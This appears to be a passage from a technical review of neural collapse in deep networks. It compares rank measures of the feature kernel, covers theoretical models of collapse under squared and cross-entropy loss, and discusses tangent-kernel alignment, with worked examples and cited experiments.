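In a trained network, small eigenvalues rarely reach zero, so the algebraic rank of K is usually as large as the number of samples or features permits. Researchers therefore measure its effective dimension. Let sᵢ be the eigenvalues of K and pᵢ = sᵢ/Tr K their shares of the total.

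The participation ratio is

(Tr K)²/Tr K² = (Σsᵢ)²/Σsᵢ² = 1/Σpᵢ².

The participation ratio never exceeds the rank, and it equals D when D eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025) point out in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* that adding a tiny eigenvalue raises the algebraic rank by one but hardly changes the participation ratio.

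The entropy-based rank is exp(−Σpᵢ log pᵢ), where pᵢ is the i-th eigenvalue divided by the sum of all eigenvalues. Like the participation ratio, it equals D when there are D equal nonzero eigenvalues, but small eigenvalues add more to it than to the participation ratio. *Connectivity structure and dynamics of nonlinear recurrent neural networks* (2024) gives the general result that the participation ratio never exceeds the entropy-based rank.

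Papers compute the entropy-based rank in two ways, and *LAYERSCOPE* (2026), a study of video and multimodal models, reports both. RankMe takes the shares from the singular values of the feature matrix, which are the square roots of the eigenvalues of K. The other version takes them from the squared singular values, after centring and rescaling the features. Taking square roots makes small values relatively larger, so RankMe gives a higher count for the same features.

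The effective dimension is

Tr K(K + κI)⁻¹ = Σ sᵢ/(sᵢ + κ).

Each term is the factor, between 0 and 1, by which a ridge readout with penalty κ multiplies the labels' component along one eigenvector. The matrix K(K + κI)⁻¹ maps labels to fitted outputs, so its trace is also the sum of each fitted output's sensitivity to its own label. *Scaling and renormalization in high-dimensional regression* (2024) follows statistical usage and calls this quantity the first "degrees of freedom" of the matrix. *Tight Kernel Query Complexity of Kernel Ridge Regression and Kernel k-means Clustering* (2019) calls it the effective statistical dimension. For the four samples with κ = 2, it is 0.8 + 0.8 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 2.6 before collapse and 1.6 after.

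### One spectrum, several answers

In this example, ten classes have 100 samples each and the features are centred. The kernel's nine between-class eigenvalues equal 1 and its 990 within-class eigenvalues equal w. When w is positive, such a kernel needs at least 999 features. The table shows how the kernel changes as w shrinks.

| | w = 0.01 | w = 0.001 | w = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NC1 (trace ratio) | 1.1 | 0.11 | 0.011 |
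| Participation ratio | 39 | 11.1 | 9.2 |
| Entropy-based rank, from eigenvalues | 211 | 19.8 | 10.1 |
| Entropy-based rank, from singular values | 891 | 589 | 211 |
| Directions that hold 99% of Tr K | 981 | 900 | 90 |
| Effective dimension, κ = 0.01 | 504 | 99 | 19 |
| Algebraic rank | 999 | 999 | 999 |

In the last column the within-class variance is about 1% of the between-class variance, and most researchers would call the network nearly collapsed. The kernel's rank is 9, 10, 19, 90, 211 or 999, depending on the measure, so "low rank" means little unless the author names the measure.

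The participation ratio settles first because it squares the eigenvalues, and the squares of the 990 small ones add very little. With equal between-class eigenvalues and small NC1, it is close to (C−1)(1 + 2·NC1), so at NC1 = 0.11 it is already within about 25% of its final value.

The effective dimension depends on how w compares with κ. In the last column, the within-class directions hold about 1% of Tr K but contribute more than half of the effective dimension, because there are 990 of them and each adds about 0.01. Unlike the participation ratio, the effective dimension also depends on the overall scale of the features. If every feature becomes ten times larger and κ stays fixed, all the eigenvalues grow by a factor of 100 and the effective dimension in the last column rises from 19 to 504, while NC1 stays at 0.011. Features can grow like this during the terminal phase, so comparing two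 checkpoints requires a rule for choosing κ.

The participation ratio also depends on whether the kernel is centred. If w is zero, so that collapse is complete, and the overall mean adds an eigenvalue of 100, the uncentred kernel has a participation ratio of 1.2, although ten of its eigenvalues are nonzero. Such a dominant mean may be common. In *Decoupling Dynamical Richness from Representation Learning*, Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024) found that the leading eigenfunction of the feature kernel was almost constant across inputs throughout training, in all their experiments but one. They leave it out when they compute an entropy-based rank.

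Estimating the dimension of the whole input distribution from a finite sample introduces a further error. Chun and colleagues show that, for large values, the reciprocal of the measured participation ratio is roughly the reciprocal of the true one plus 1/P + 1/Q, for P sampled inputs and Q sampled neurons. Recording the whole layer leaves only the 1/P term. With 1,000 inputs, a true value of 300 would then be measured as about 231, while a true value near 9 would hardly change. Small samples therefore make the fall in dimension during collapse look smaller than it is.

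### Rank measures on trained networks

Truong and Phan (2026), in *Beyond Coordinate Gauge*, tracked several of these counts through collapse. They trained networks with five hidden layers of 512 units on MNIST, using cross-entropy for 200 epochs and then squared loss for 400. In three of the networks, they compared the last-layer features at the end of the cross-entropy phase with those at the first epoch when NC1 fell below 0.01. The dominant low-dimensional part of the spectrum was already largely present at the end of the cross-entropy phase, and the squared-loss phase mainly removed a tail of weak directions.

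The table shows this order, with the participation ratio near its limit long before the tail is gone. The comparison begins after 200 epochs of training, so it does not show how the dominant part formed.

Truong and Phan also use a thresholded rank, which counts the singular values above 10⁻⁴ times the largest. Singular values are square roots of eigenvalues, so in the worked example this count would stay at 999 until w fell below 10⁻⁸, when NC1 would be about 10⁻⁶.

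Koromilas and colleagues measured the entropy-based rank of the between-class covariance, which is C−1 for the simplex frame. A ResNet-18 trained with cross-entropy reached 8.6 out of 9 on CIFAR-10 but only 57.1 out of 99 on CIFAR-100, so its class centres on CIFAR-100 were far from the frame. Two losses they designed, which fix the length of every feature and classifier vector at 1, reached 9.0 and 99.0 on the two datasets. The cross-entropy classifier weights on CIFAR-100 came closer to the frame than the centres did, at 89.7, but some of that gap may come from the formula. The paper computes the rank of the weights from the singular values of W, and the rank of the centres from the eigenvalues of a covariance, which are squared singular values.

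They test NC1 by computing the same rank on the covariance within each class, and cross-entropy scored 22.5 on CIFAR-10 and 96.4 on CIFAR-100. The entropy-based rank does not depend on scale, so this test cannot detect a class shrinking evenly towards its mean. In the worked example, each class has 99 equal within-class eigenvalues, so the rank within a class is 99 in every column of the table. A high value shows that the remaining spread points in many directions, not that the spread is large. Their measure of the distance between samples of the same class is better evidence. It was 0.69 and 1.05 for cross-entropy, against 0.10 and 0.05 for one of their losses.

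*Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers* (2026) also computes the participation ratio and a numerical rank for each class, and compares both with NC1 as possible warning signs of poor generalisation. Its rank therefore describes the features of a single class, not the whole of K.

### A measure with collapse as a special case

Nam and colleagues compare the features with the network's own outputs instead of with the labels. Their measure is

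D_LR = 1 − CKA(K, ŶŶᵀ),

where ŶŶᵀ is the kernel built from the outputs. CKA, or centred kernel alignment, treats two centred kernels as long lists of numbers and takes the cosine between them. D_LR therefore lies between 0 and 1, and it is 0 when the centred feature kernel is a multiple of the centred output kernel. The last layer then has nothing left to select, because the features contain only the directions that the outputs use.

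When D_LR = 0, collapse follows if the network fits the labels exactly and the classes are equal in size. The output kernel is then YYᵀ, whose centred form is n times P_B, so D_LR = 0 requires the centred K to be a multiple of P_B. It then has no nonzero within-class eigenvalues (NC1) and C−1 equal between-class ones (NC2). D_LR does not need class labels, so it also applies to regression. A ResNet-18 trained to output the digit in an MNIST image as a single number used two features, one of them constant.

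A small D_LR is weaker evidence of collapse than a D_LR of zero because CKA, like the participation ratio, depends on the squares of the eigenvalues. In the worked example with w = 0.01, D_LR is about 0.005 even though the within-class variance exceeds the between-class variance. If the same within-class variance were spread evenly over the other 503 directions of a 512-feature layer, D_LR would be about 0.011. The ResNet-18 classifiers in the paper scored between 0.003 and 0.053, which does not rule out substantial within-class spread.

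Nam and colleagues trained a convolutional network on MNIST in two ways. Training all layers gave a D_LR of 0.043 and a test accuracy of 99.1%. Training only the last layer, which keeps K fixed at its initial value, gave a D_LR of 0.51 and a test accuracy of 96.8%. Both networks fitted at least 99.7% of the training data, so a good fit does not require a compressed kernel. The compression came from training the earlier layers.

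Training those layers is not always enough. A VGG-16 network on CIFAR-100 scored 0.073 with batch normalisation, which rescales activations within each batch, and 0.66 without it. With normalisation, about 100 eigenvalues of the feature kernel, one per class, were much larger than the rest, while without it the eigenvalues decayed slowly across the 4,096 features. Both networks fitted nearly all the training data, but test accuracy was 72.0% with normalisation and 21.7% without.

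The paper also reports two cases in which the original NC1 measure was misleading. In one, strong weight decay and a negligible learning rate shrank the weights of a network on MNIST almost to zero. The network's training accuracy stayed at about 10%, but NC1 fell from 1.2 × 10⁵ to 7.5 × 10⁻¹⁴, as if the classes had collapsed completely, while D_LR rose from 0.59 to 1.0. In exact arithmetic, NC1 does not change when all features shrink by the same factor. The pseudoinverse probably caused the drop, because when computed numerically it treats very small between-class eigenvalues as zero.

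In the other case, they divided the training targets by a constant α, which makes training lazier as α grows. As α rose from 0.2 to 20, D_LR increased from 0.049 to 0.56, as expected, but NC1 fell from 2.3 × 10⁴ to 810. The trace ratio avoids this numerical problem because it has no pseudoinverse.

Compression also does not require meaningful labels. When Nam and colleagues shuffled all the CIFAR-10 labels, a ResNet-18 still fitted every training image and reached a D_LR of 0.034, compared with 0.031 with the true labels. Its test accuracy was 9.5%, no better than guessing.

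## 2020–2022: Theories that treat features as free variables

Mixon, Parshall and Pi (2020), in *Neural collapse with unconstrained features*, proposed a model simple enough to analyse. They replaced everything below the readout with one feature vector for each training sample and let gradient descent adjust these vectors directly. They reasoned that a network that fits its training set must be able to give the samples a very wide range of features, and they considered the extreme case where any features are possible. Much of the later theory starts from this free-feature model. Its objective is J(W, Φ) from the background section, with or without the two penalties.

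The model has no inputs, no layers and no weights shared between samples. It assigns no features to new inputs, so it cannot describe generalisation or collapse on test data.

Fang, He and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Deep Neural Networks via Layer-Peeled Model*, derived nearly the same model from ordinary training with weight decay. They replaced the penalty with two limits, one on the size of the readout weights and one on the size of all the other weights. They then assumed that the features a network can produce under the second limit form a ball, containing exactly the feature matrices up to a certain total squared length. They admit that this derivation lacks rigour, but defend it by proving that collapse does not emerge if the limit uses any norm other than the Euclidean one, which also shows how much the result depends on the assumed ball.

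### Why samples with the same label share one feature

Suppose the feature penalty μ is positive, and hold W fixed. Sample i then enters J only through

ℓ(Wφᵢ, yᵢ) + (μ/2)‖φᵢ‖²,

where ℓ is the loss on one sample and yᵢ is its label. Cross-entropy and the squared loss are both convex in the scores, and the scores are linear in φᵢ, so the loss term is convex in φᵢ. The penalty is strictly convex. The sum therefore has exactly one stationary point, which depends on W, μ and the label and on nothing else. For the squared loss it is (WᵀW + μI)⁻¹Wᵀyᵢ. Two samples with the same label must share one feature at every stationary point of J, saddle points included, and this is NC1, so K has rank at most C.

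The argument fails if μ is zero, because the loss then does not change when φᵢ moves in a direction that W maps to zero. A layer with k features has at least k − C such directions.

The same reasoning gives a rate. Under gradient flow each feature obeys dφ/dt = −Wᵀ∇ℓ(Wφ) − μφ. Let δ = φᵢ − φⱼ be the difference between two samples with the same label. Then

½ d‖δ‖²/dt = −(Wφᵢ − Wφⱼ)·(∇ℓ(Wφᵢ) − ∇ℓ(Wφⱼ)) − μ‖δ‖² ≤ −μ‖δ‖²,

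because the gradient of a convex function never decreases along the line from one point to another. The two features approach each other at least as fast as e^(−μt), whatever the readout does in the meantime.

The unconstrained features model ignores the inputs, so Wu and Mondelli (2025), in *Neural Collapse beyond the Unconstrained Features Model*, call it data-agnostic. In the model, two nearly identical images with different labels are as easy to separate as any other pair, and random labels should produce collapse as readily as real ones. Zhu, Ding and colleagues (2021), in *A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features*, confirmed the prediction about random labels by training heavily overparameterised networks on them. The clusters that Yang and colleagues found within classes are evidence against the model, because with μ > 0 it has no stationary point where a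 class keeps such clusters.

Zhu and colleagues justify using the feature penalty in place of ordinary weight decay by arguing that, for bounded inputs, small weights imply small features. They also found that a ResNet-18 collapsed in much the same way and performed comparably under either penalty. But small weights only limit the total size of the features, which is a weaker condition than the separate quadratic penalty on each sample that the proof of NC1 needs.

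### Collapse as the global optimum

The penalties also explain the arrangement of the class centres. Write Z = WΦ for the matrix of outputs. Among all the ways to factor a given Z, the smallest possible value of (λ/2)‖W‖² + (μ/2)‖Φ‖² is √(λμ) times the sum of the singular values of Z. If k ≥ C, minimising J therefore amounts to minimising

loss(Z) + √(λμ) · (sum of the singular values of Z),

which is a convex problem in Z.

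If the classes have equal size, renaming them does not change this problem. By convexity, averaging any optimal Z over all renamings therefore gives another optimal solution, in which every sample has one score for its own class and another score shared by all the wrong classes. Cross-entropy ignores a constant added to all of a sample's scores, and the sum of singular values is smallest when the scores add up to zero, so this solution is a multiple of the centred label matrix. Its factors with the smallest penalty give a kernel with C − 1 equal non-zero eigenvalues, which is the kernel of a simplex frame.

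This argument shows that a collapsed optimum exists. Several theorems show that there is no other kind.

Fang and colleagues prove it for cross-entropy with limits on W and Φ, classes of equal size and k ≥ C − 1. Zhu and colleagues prove it for classes of equal size and k ≥ C, using cross-entropy with penalties on the readout, the features and the bias, which is closer to ordinary training. At the optimum, every feature in class c equals √(λ/(μn)) times the readout row w_c, so NC3 holds as well.

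For the squared loss, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On the Optimization Landscape of Neural Collapse under MSE Loss*, find that the optimum has NC1 and NC3 if λμ < n, in the units of J. If λμ is larger, the optimum is W = 0 and Φ = 0, and the network learns nothing. When k ≥ C and the bias has little or no penalty, the class means form a simplex around the origin and K has rank C − 1. Without a bias, the class means are orthogonal vectors of equal length, and K is a multiple of the label kernel, with rank C. The two cases differ only in the overall mean. Tirer and Bruna (2022), in *Extended Unconstrained Features Model for Exploring Deep Neural Collapse*, characterise the squared-loss optimum with no bias, with an unpenalised bias, and with one more layer between features and outputs. *Deep Neural Collapse Is Provably Optimal for the Deep Unconstrained Features Model* (2023) covers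 deeper stacks.

Zhu and colleagues prove that when k > C, the cross-entropy objective J has no local minima worse than collapse. Every stationary point is either a global minimum or a strict saddle, a point from which the objective curves downward in at least one direction. Their proof finds that direction among the features that W maps to zero, which is why it needs k to exceed C. Zhou and colleagues prove the corresponding result for the squared loss. Gradient descent from a random start almost surely escapes strict saddles, so in this model it ends in collapse. Neither result limits how long the escape takes.

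To test whether the choice of optimiser matters, Zhu and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on MNIST and CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs with stochastic gradient descent, Adam and L-BFGS (a method that also estimates curvature). All three optimisers led to collapse. Zhu and colleagues also fixed the readout to a simplex frame before training and cut the number of features to the number of classes, which saved over 20% of the memory for ResNet-18 without hurting test performance.

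### Minority collapse

The averaging argument needs classes of equal size, because swapping a class of 5,000 images with a class of 50 changes the loss. Fang and colleagues studied unequal classes, with C_A majority classes of n_A samples each and C_B minority classes of n_B samples each, and varied the ratio R = n_A/n_B. They collected the inner products among class means and readout rows in a 2C×2C matrix, which makes the problem convex, so a computer can solve it.

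As R grows, the angles between the readout rows of the minority classes shrink. At a finite value of R they reach zero, and the rows coincide. The network then gives every minority class the same probability for every input, so it cannot tell them apart. Fang and colleagues call this minority collapse. It sets in at a smaller R when the limits on the weights and features are tighter, which corresponds to stronger weight decay. The finite threshold is a numerical finding. Their theorem establishes only that the differences between the minority rows tend to zero as R goes to infinity. (The squared loss without a bias has an explicit threshold: a class with λμ samples or fewer gets a zero feature.)

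Once the minority rows coincide, samples from different minority classes have the same strictly convex objective, so their optimal features also coincide. The rank of K then falls to at most C_A + 1. The kernel loses directions that the labels support, so low rank alone does not show that training has gone well.

Fang and colleagues predicted this before anyone had looked for it in a network, then tested it by training VGG and ResNet networks on unbalanced versions of FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10. Three, five or seven of the ten classes were majority classes, and training used cross-entropy for 350 epochs. The angles between the minority rows fell to zero once R was large enough. For VGG-13 on CIFAR-10 with seven majority classes, the model also predicted the value of R at which this happened, under two strengths of weight decay. When each minority class had only five or six images, test accuracy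 on those classes fell as the majority classes grew, although the minority data had not changed. A network in this state cannot reach zero training error, so it never enters the terminal phase. Of the free-feature model's results, this is the strongest evidence that the model captures something about real training, because the prediction came first and the experiments could have failed to confirm it.

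### Gradient flow under the squared loss

The optimality theorems all penalise or limit the features. The main analyses of how training reaches collapse in this model omit the feature penalty, so the guaranteed rate e^(−μt) does not apply to them.

Mixon and colleagues use the squared loss with a bias and no penalties, and start W and Φ at random with a small size ε. At first the product WΦ is negligible next to the labels. Dropping it makes the equations linear: the readout drives the features, and the features drive the readout. The solution splits into parts that behave differently:

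| Part of (W, Φ) | Behaviour in the linear stage |
|---|---|
| Each feature equals its class's readout row divided by √n, and the rows sum to zero | grows as e^(√n t) |
| The same with the opposite sign | shrinks as e^(−√n t) |
| A component common to all classes | changes by a bounded factor |
| Differences between samples of one class | does not change |

The growing part is already collapsed, but it is a very small part of a random start. If all entries begin with equal variance, its expected share of the total squared size is (C − 1)/(C(n + 1)), or about 1 in 5,600 for ten classes of 5,000 samples each. The differences within each class do not shrink in this stage, but they become small relative to the collapsed part as it grows.

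Once W and Φ are no longer small, the linear equations fail. Mixon and colleagues then show that if the flow starts exactly in the collapsed part, with the bias equal for all classes, it stays there and obeys

dW/dt = √n W − WWᵀW.

Each squared singular value s of W follows ds/dt = 2s(√n − s). It rises along an S-shaped curve to √n, unless it starts at zero, where it stays. If W starts with rank C − 1, its C − 1 nonzero singular values all end up equal, which gives the simplex frame. A random start is not exactly in this subspace, and the paper does not prove that the flow stays near it. The flow did stay near it in simulations with three classes, three samples per class and 15 features.

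Their simulations also ended closer to exact collapse the smaller ε was. The full equation for the within-class differences explains this. Let D be the matrix of differences between samples and their class means. The labels and the bias are the same for every sample of a class, so they cancel, and

dD/dt = −WᵀW D.

The differences decay at a final rate of √n in directions that the readout uses and keep their initial size in directions that it does not use. In the simulation, the final readout uses two directions, so the differences remain in the other 13. K therefore keeps its initial rank, although its participation ratio falls. The 2020 measure of NC1 does not detect the remaining differences when they are orthogonal to the class means.

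### The central path

Han, Papyan and Donoho (2022), in *Neural Collapse Under MSE Loss*, simplified the problem in another way. Let W* be the best readout for the current features. Without penalties, the squared loss splits exactly:

loss(W, Φ) = loss(W*, Φ) + ½‖(W − W*)Φ‖².

The last term measures how far the readout lags behind its best value. Han and colleagues trained three network architectures on five datasets with the squared loss, observed collapse, and found that the lag was small throughout training. They therefore studied the central path, on which W equals W* at all times and only the features evolve. Li and Huang's fast-readout assumption is the same idea.

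On this path Han and colleagues derive exact dynamics that predict collapse, but for features that they continually renormalise. The need for this step follows from an equation for ΦΦᵀ, which has the same non-zero eigenvalues as K. Li and Huang write the flow of the features as dΦ/dt = WᵀRᵀ − μΦ, where R = Y − Ŷ is the remaining error. The best readout satisfies λW = RᵀΦᵀ. Multiplying the flow by Φᵀ and adding the transpose gives

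d(ΦΦᵀ)/dt = 2λWᵀW − 2μΦΦᵀ.

If μ is zero, no term on the right-hand side is negative, so no eigenvalue of K can fall. Zhou and colleagues make the related criticism that the loss in Han's analysis penalises the readout but not the features, so without renormalisation the readout shrinks to zero and the features grow without limit. The theory therefore derives collapse only in the sense that the spread becomes negligible compared with the distances between class means, and not rank compression of the raw kernel, which requires μ > 0.

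*Perturbation Analysis of Neural Collapse* (2022) proves, with fewer assumptions than Han and colleagues made, that a measure of NC1 strictly decreases along the central path until it reaches zero.

The measurements in real networks support only one of the two assumptions behind the central path, that the readout keeps up with the features. They do not show that the features move as free variables would, since in a network the features of all samples depend on the same weights.

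### Cross-entropy without weight decay

Under cross-entropy without penalties the loss has no minimum, so W and Φ grow for ever, and the question becomes which direction they settle into. Ji, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *An Unconstrained Layer-Peeled Perspective on Neural Collapse*, answer it through the margin, the smallest gap between a sample's correct score and its best wrong score. They prove that

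margin ≤ (‖W‖² + ‖Φ‖²) / (2(C − 1)√n),

with equality only for a collapsed solution in which W and Φ have the same size. Collapse thus gives the largest margin for a given total size.

They then show that if the total loss ever falls below log 2, which guarantees that every sample is classified correctly, any limit of the direction of (W, Φ) under the flow satisfies the first-order (Karush–Kuhn–Tucker, or KKT) conditions for the largest margin. The loss condition is mild, since collapse appears in the terminal phase. But the margin problem is not convex, so a point can satisfy the first-order conditions without maximizing the margin.

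Ji and colleagues give an example with four classes whose centres point north, south, east and west. The model classifies every sample correctly, and the gradient is parallel to the weights and features (W, Φ), so gradient flow that starts there increases their norm without changing their direction. The centred feature kernel has rank two, whereas collapse would give rank three. A small change of direction lowers the loss at the same norm, and they prove that every non-collapsed direction allows such a change. From this they conclude that gradient descent finds only collapse.

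That last step is open to doubt because standard results on escaping saddles concern stationary points at a finite distance, while these directions are reached only in the limit of infinite growth. According to *Diagonalizing the Softmax* (Garrod, Keating and Thrampoulidis, 2025), it remained unknown whether the flow converges to collapse, even with classes of equal size.

Ji and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on MNIST and CIFAR-10 without weight decay, and all their measures of collapse fell. This is good evidence that real networks do not need an explicit penalty to approach collapse, but the approach should be very slow. Once every sample is classified correctly, the gradient shrinks exponentially as the scores grow, so the scores grow roughly like log t, where t is training time. The squared lengths of the class means grow at the same rate, while within-class spread in directions that do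 not affect the scores stays constant. In the free-feature model, the ratio of within-class to between-class variance therefore falls like 1/log t, and reducing it tenfold means raising the training time to the tenth power. Ji and colleagues plotted their results against log(log t).

### A solvable start for cross-entropy

In December 2025, Garrod and colleagues proved convergence for a special family of starting points, assuming classes of equal size, no penalties, and a number of classes C that is a power of two. The starting points use a Sylvester Hadamard matrix, a square table of +1s and −1s whose rows are orthogonal. Its non-constant columns give C − 1 contrasts between groups of classes, and W and Φ start as combinations of these contrasts with positive strengths a₁, …, a_(C−1).

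Cross-entropy is hard to analyse because the softmax, the step that turns scores into probabilities, normally mixes all directions. Garrod and colleagues show that with this start it does not. If the scores are a combination of Hadamard contrasts, so are the probabilities, and therefore so is every update. The contrasts stay fixed for all time, and only their strengths change. With four classes, after rescaling the strengths and time, the equation for the first strength is

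da₁/dt = (2a₁/D)(e^(−2(a₁+a₂)) + e^(−2(a₁+a₃))),

where D is 1 plus the sum of e^(−2(aᵢ+aⱼ)) over the three pairs. The other two equations have the same form. Collapse corresponds to equal strengths.

They prove that the strengths' shares of their total always become equal, as long as every strength starts above zero. The proof shows that the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ, between equal shares and the actual shares falls at every moment until the shares are equal. The equations have an approximate closed-form solution only while the strengths are small, and no exact one.

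The theorem shows the flow producing only the equal-angle arrangement of NC2, because NC1 and NC3 already hold at initialization. All samples of a class start with the same feature (NC1). Garrod and colleagues also assume that W and Φ have the same strengths, which aligns the readout with the class means (NC3).

Training can take a very long time to reach collapse. In the four-arrow arrangement from Ji and colleagues, a₃ = 0 and a₁ = a₂. If a₃ starts at exactly zero, it stays there. Otherwise, while a₃ is much smaller than the other two, it grows roughly as their square, and they grow only logarithmically. Starting from a₁ = a₂ = 1 and a₃ = 0.1, a₃ takes several hundred thousand units of rescaled time to reach half the size of the others. If it starts at 0.01 instead, it takes more than 10⁶⁰. Until then, the kernel has an effective rank close to two, and the network classifies everything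 correctly.

With eight or more classes, the path can also move away from collapse for a while. In a run with eight classes, Garrod and colleagues started four strengths at 1 and three at 0.001. After a brief fall, the usual squared distance from equal strengths rose for the rest of the run, although the theorem guarantees that it eventually goes to zero. With two or four classes, this distance always falls.

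Ordinary training rarely shows these delays, which Garrod and colleagues attribute to its random start. When W and Φ begin with small random entries, the early growth has the same rate √n that Mixon and colleagues found for the squared loss. By the end of that stage the scores are close to a simplex, and closer still with a smaller initial size and a greater width. In simulations with four classes, random starts went through the same two stages as Hadamard starts, a long wait near zero and then rapid growth followed by a slow drift towards equal strengths. The match was worse with 16 classes.

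## 2020–2023: Tangent kernels that align with the labels

The free-feature model lets each sample's features move independently, but in a real network all samples share the same weights, so a training step that fits one sample also changes the features and outputs of others. The tangent kernel Θ measures the strength of this effect. Between 2020 and 2022, several groups found that Θ changes early in the training of finite networks and comes to align with the labels. Seleznova and colleagues then assumed this alignment and derived neural collapse from it.

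### The tangent kernel changes early

In *Deep learning versus kernel learning*, Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020) tracked the tangent kernel of a ResNet-20 over 200 epochs on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They measured the change between two points in training as one minus the cosine between the two kernels, which ignores overall scale. The kernel changed fastest in the first two or three epochs, then kept changing at a slow, steady rate. The same happened with a constant learning rate, so drops in the learning rate did not cause the slowdown.

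To test whether the changed kernel was also better, they trained the network normally up to some epoch, replaced it with its linear approximation at that point, which freezes Θ, and continued training. Freezing after three or four epochs gave an error at least three times lower than freezing at the start, and freezing after 30 to 90 epochs matched full training.

These results show that Θ quickly becomes more useful for the task, but Fort and colleagues did not compare it with the labels. *GradPCA* (2025), which uses the average gradient of each class to detect inputs unlike the training data, nevertheless cites their study as evidence that alignment emerges early.

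Baratin, George and colleagues (2020), in *Implicit Regularization via Neural Feature Alignment*, compared the tangent kernel Θ with the labels. They trained a VGG-19 on CIFAR-10 with cross-entropy and computed Θ on batches of 100 images, a 1,000×1,000 matrix because each image has ten outputs. By the time the network fitted all its training data, the average eigenvalue had grown more than a hundredfold, and the large eigenvalues had grown fastest. Early in training, the entropy-based rank of Θ fell to less than 10% of its initial value, and the top 40 eigenvalues came to make up over 70% of the total. The centred alignment (CKA) between Θ and the labels rose during training.

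When half the labels were random, the rank fell to just under 20% of its initial value instead of 10%. With many random labels, the rank fell while test accuracy was improving and rose again once the network began to overfit. With a learning rate of 0.003 instead of 0.01, the rank settled about three times higher.

The score that Baratin and colleagues used is a poor measure of the feature kernel K. They combined all the label entries into one vector and compared the tangent kernel Θ with the rank-one matrix built from that vector. The readout contributes one copy of K to Θ for each output, and these copies score at most 1/√(C(C−1)) for C classes, or 0.105 for ten, even if K has collapsed completely. Baratin and colleagues could not explain why the top layers scored lower than several intermediate layers, which scored above 0.5. This limit may be the reason, at least for the readout.

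### Silent alignment

In 2021 Atanasov, Bordelon and Pehlevan found that Θ can align with the task before the loss has fallen noticeably, an effect they called silent alignment. It occurs in networks that start from small weights and train on whitened data, which are inputs whose coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance. Θ takes its final shape while it is still small, and afterwards only its scale grows. The trained network then computes the same function as kernel regression with the final Θ.

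A two-layer linear network with one output shows how this happens. Jiang, Cohen and Li (2025), in *Understanding the Evolution of the Neural Tangent Kernel*, describe such a network after a short initial period by a readout strength c and a vector v of N numbers, one per sample. Its outputs on the training set are cv, and its tangent kernel is

Θ = c²XᵀX + vvᵀ.

Suppose that XᵀX = I, and let y be the vector of targets. Under gradient flow on the squared loss,

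dv/dt = c(y − cv) and dc/dt = v·(y − cv).

While the outputs are tiny, the part of v along y grows as e^(‖y‖t) and the rest of v barely changes, so v soon points along y. Its length comes close to c, because c² − ‖v‖² stays constant and starts near zero. The kernel is then c²(I + ŷŷᵀ), where ŷ is the unit vector along y, and the outputs are c²ŷ, which can still be far smaller than the targets. After that, only c² changes, so the loss falls after the kernel's shape is set.

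In this example, the feature kernel K = vvᵀ has rank one and is completely aligned with the targets. The tangent kernel Θ still has full rank N, and its eigenvalue along y is only twice the others.

Without whitening, v first grows along XᵀXy but must end up parallel to y to fit the targets, so Θ keeps rotating while the loss falls. Atanasov and colleagues likewise found that unwhitened data can weaken silent alignment.

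### Later evidence on timing and causes

Gradient flow may leave out one cause of alignment, the finite learning rate. In gradient descent with learning rate η, the largest eigenvalue of the loss's matrix of second derivatives, called the sharpness, tends to rise to about 2/η and then hover there. Jiang and colleagues trained networks to the same loss with different learning rates and found that the final Θ aligned better with the targets when the learning rate was larger.

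In a four-layer network trained on about 2,000 CIFAR-10 images from two classes, the alignment score rose by 0.0029 to 0.0065 per step when sharpness was falling. When sharpness was rising, the change per step was between −0.0014 and 0.0003. A small vision transformer showed the same pattern. Adding a sharpness penalty to gradient flow also increased alignment, which is evidence that falling sharpness helps cause the increase.

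Alignment can come late in training. *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026) studies a network with one hidden layer that learns addition modulo 97. Task-related structure in Θ strengthened between updates 3,000 and 20,000, although training accuracy had already levelled off for much of that time. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) describes alignment rising as networks move from lazy to rich learning during grokking, in which networks perform well on test data only long after they fit the training data. The paper measures the "last-layer" tangent kernel, which is the feature kernel K, so its result applies directly to K.

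Alignment can also occur without feature learning. *Label-NTK Alignments and A Tighter Convergence Bound in the NTK Regime* (2026) reports that both the labels and the remaining errors align with the eigenvalue spectrum of Θ throughout training. It uses this alignment to prove a faster convergence rate in the regime where Θ hardly moves. A high alignment score alone is therefore weak evidence that a network has reshaped its features.

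### Local elasticity

*The Local Elasticity of Neural Networks* (He and Su, 2019) had described a related effect in single training steps. A network is locally elastic if a step on one input changes its predictions for similar inputs much more than for dissimilar ones. Linear classifiers do not show this effect. *Envisioning Future Deep Learning Theories* (2021) measures local elasticity by taking a step on input x and dividing the size of the change in the scores of another input x′ by the size of the change in the scores of x. In a pretrained VGG-19, this ratio depended on how similar the two images were in meaning.

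In *Dynamics of Local Elasticity During Training of Neural Nets*, Dan, Mukherjee and colleagues (2021) proposed a revised measure of local elasticity, the tendency of a training step on one sample to mostly change predictions within that sample's class. In networks trained on SVHN, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the revised measure detected this tendency much more clearly than the original.

For a small step on sample j, the ratio is Θ(i, j)/Θ(j, j) if the outputs do not interact, where Θ is the tangent kernel. A classifier is therefore locally elastic when Θ has large entries for pairs in the same class and small entries for other pairs.

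The review *Neural Collapse* (2022) presents models of locally elastic networks as one way to explain collapse. Zhang, Wang and Su built such a model in 2021. In their stochastic differential equations, samples influence one another more strongly within a class than across classes, which leads to collapse. Seleznova and colleagues object that these equations imitate training but are not explicitly linked to a network's gradient flow.

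### A tangent kernel with three values

Seleznova and colleagues analyze gradient flow on the squared loss, with a bias, no penalties, classes of equal size, and more features than classes. Their main assumption is that Θ and the feature tangent kernel, which governs how the features change, each take only three values: τ_d for a sample with itself, τ_s for two samples of the same class, and τ_o for samples of different classes, with τ_d > τ_s > τ_o ≥ 0. The values can differ between the two kernels. The assumption also includes no interaction between different outputs or between different features.

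A kernel of this form has three distinct eigenvalues. The last column lists them for C = 10 classes of n = 100 samples each, with kernel values 1.0, 0.5 and 0.1.

| Part of the error | Number of directions | Eigenvalue | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all samples | 1 | ν_global = ν_class + Nτ_o | 140.5 |
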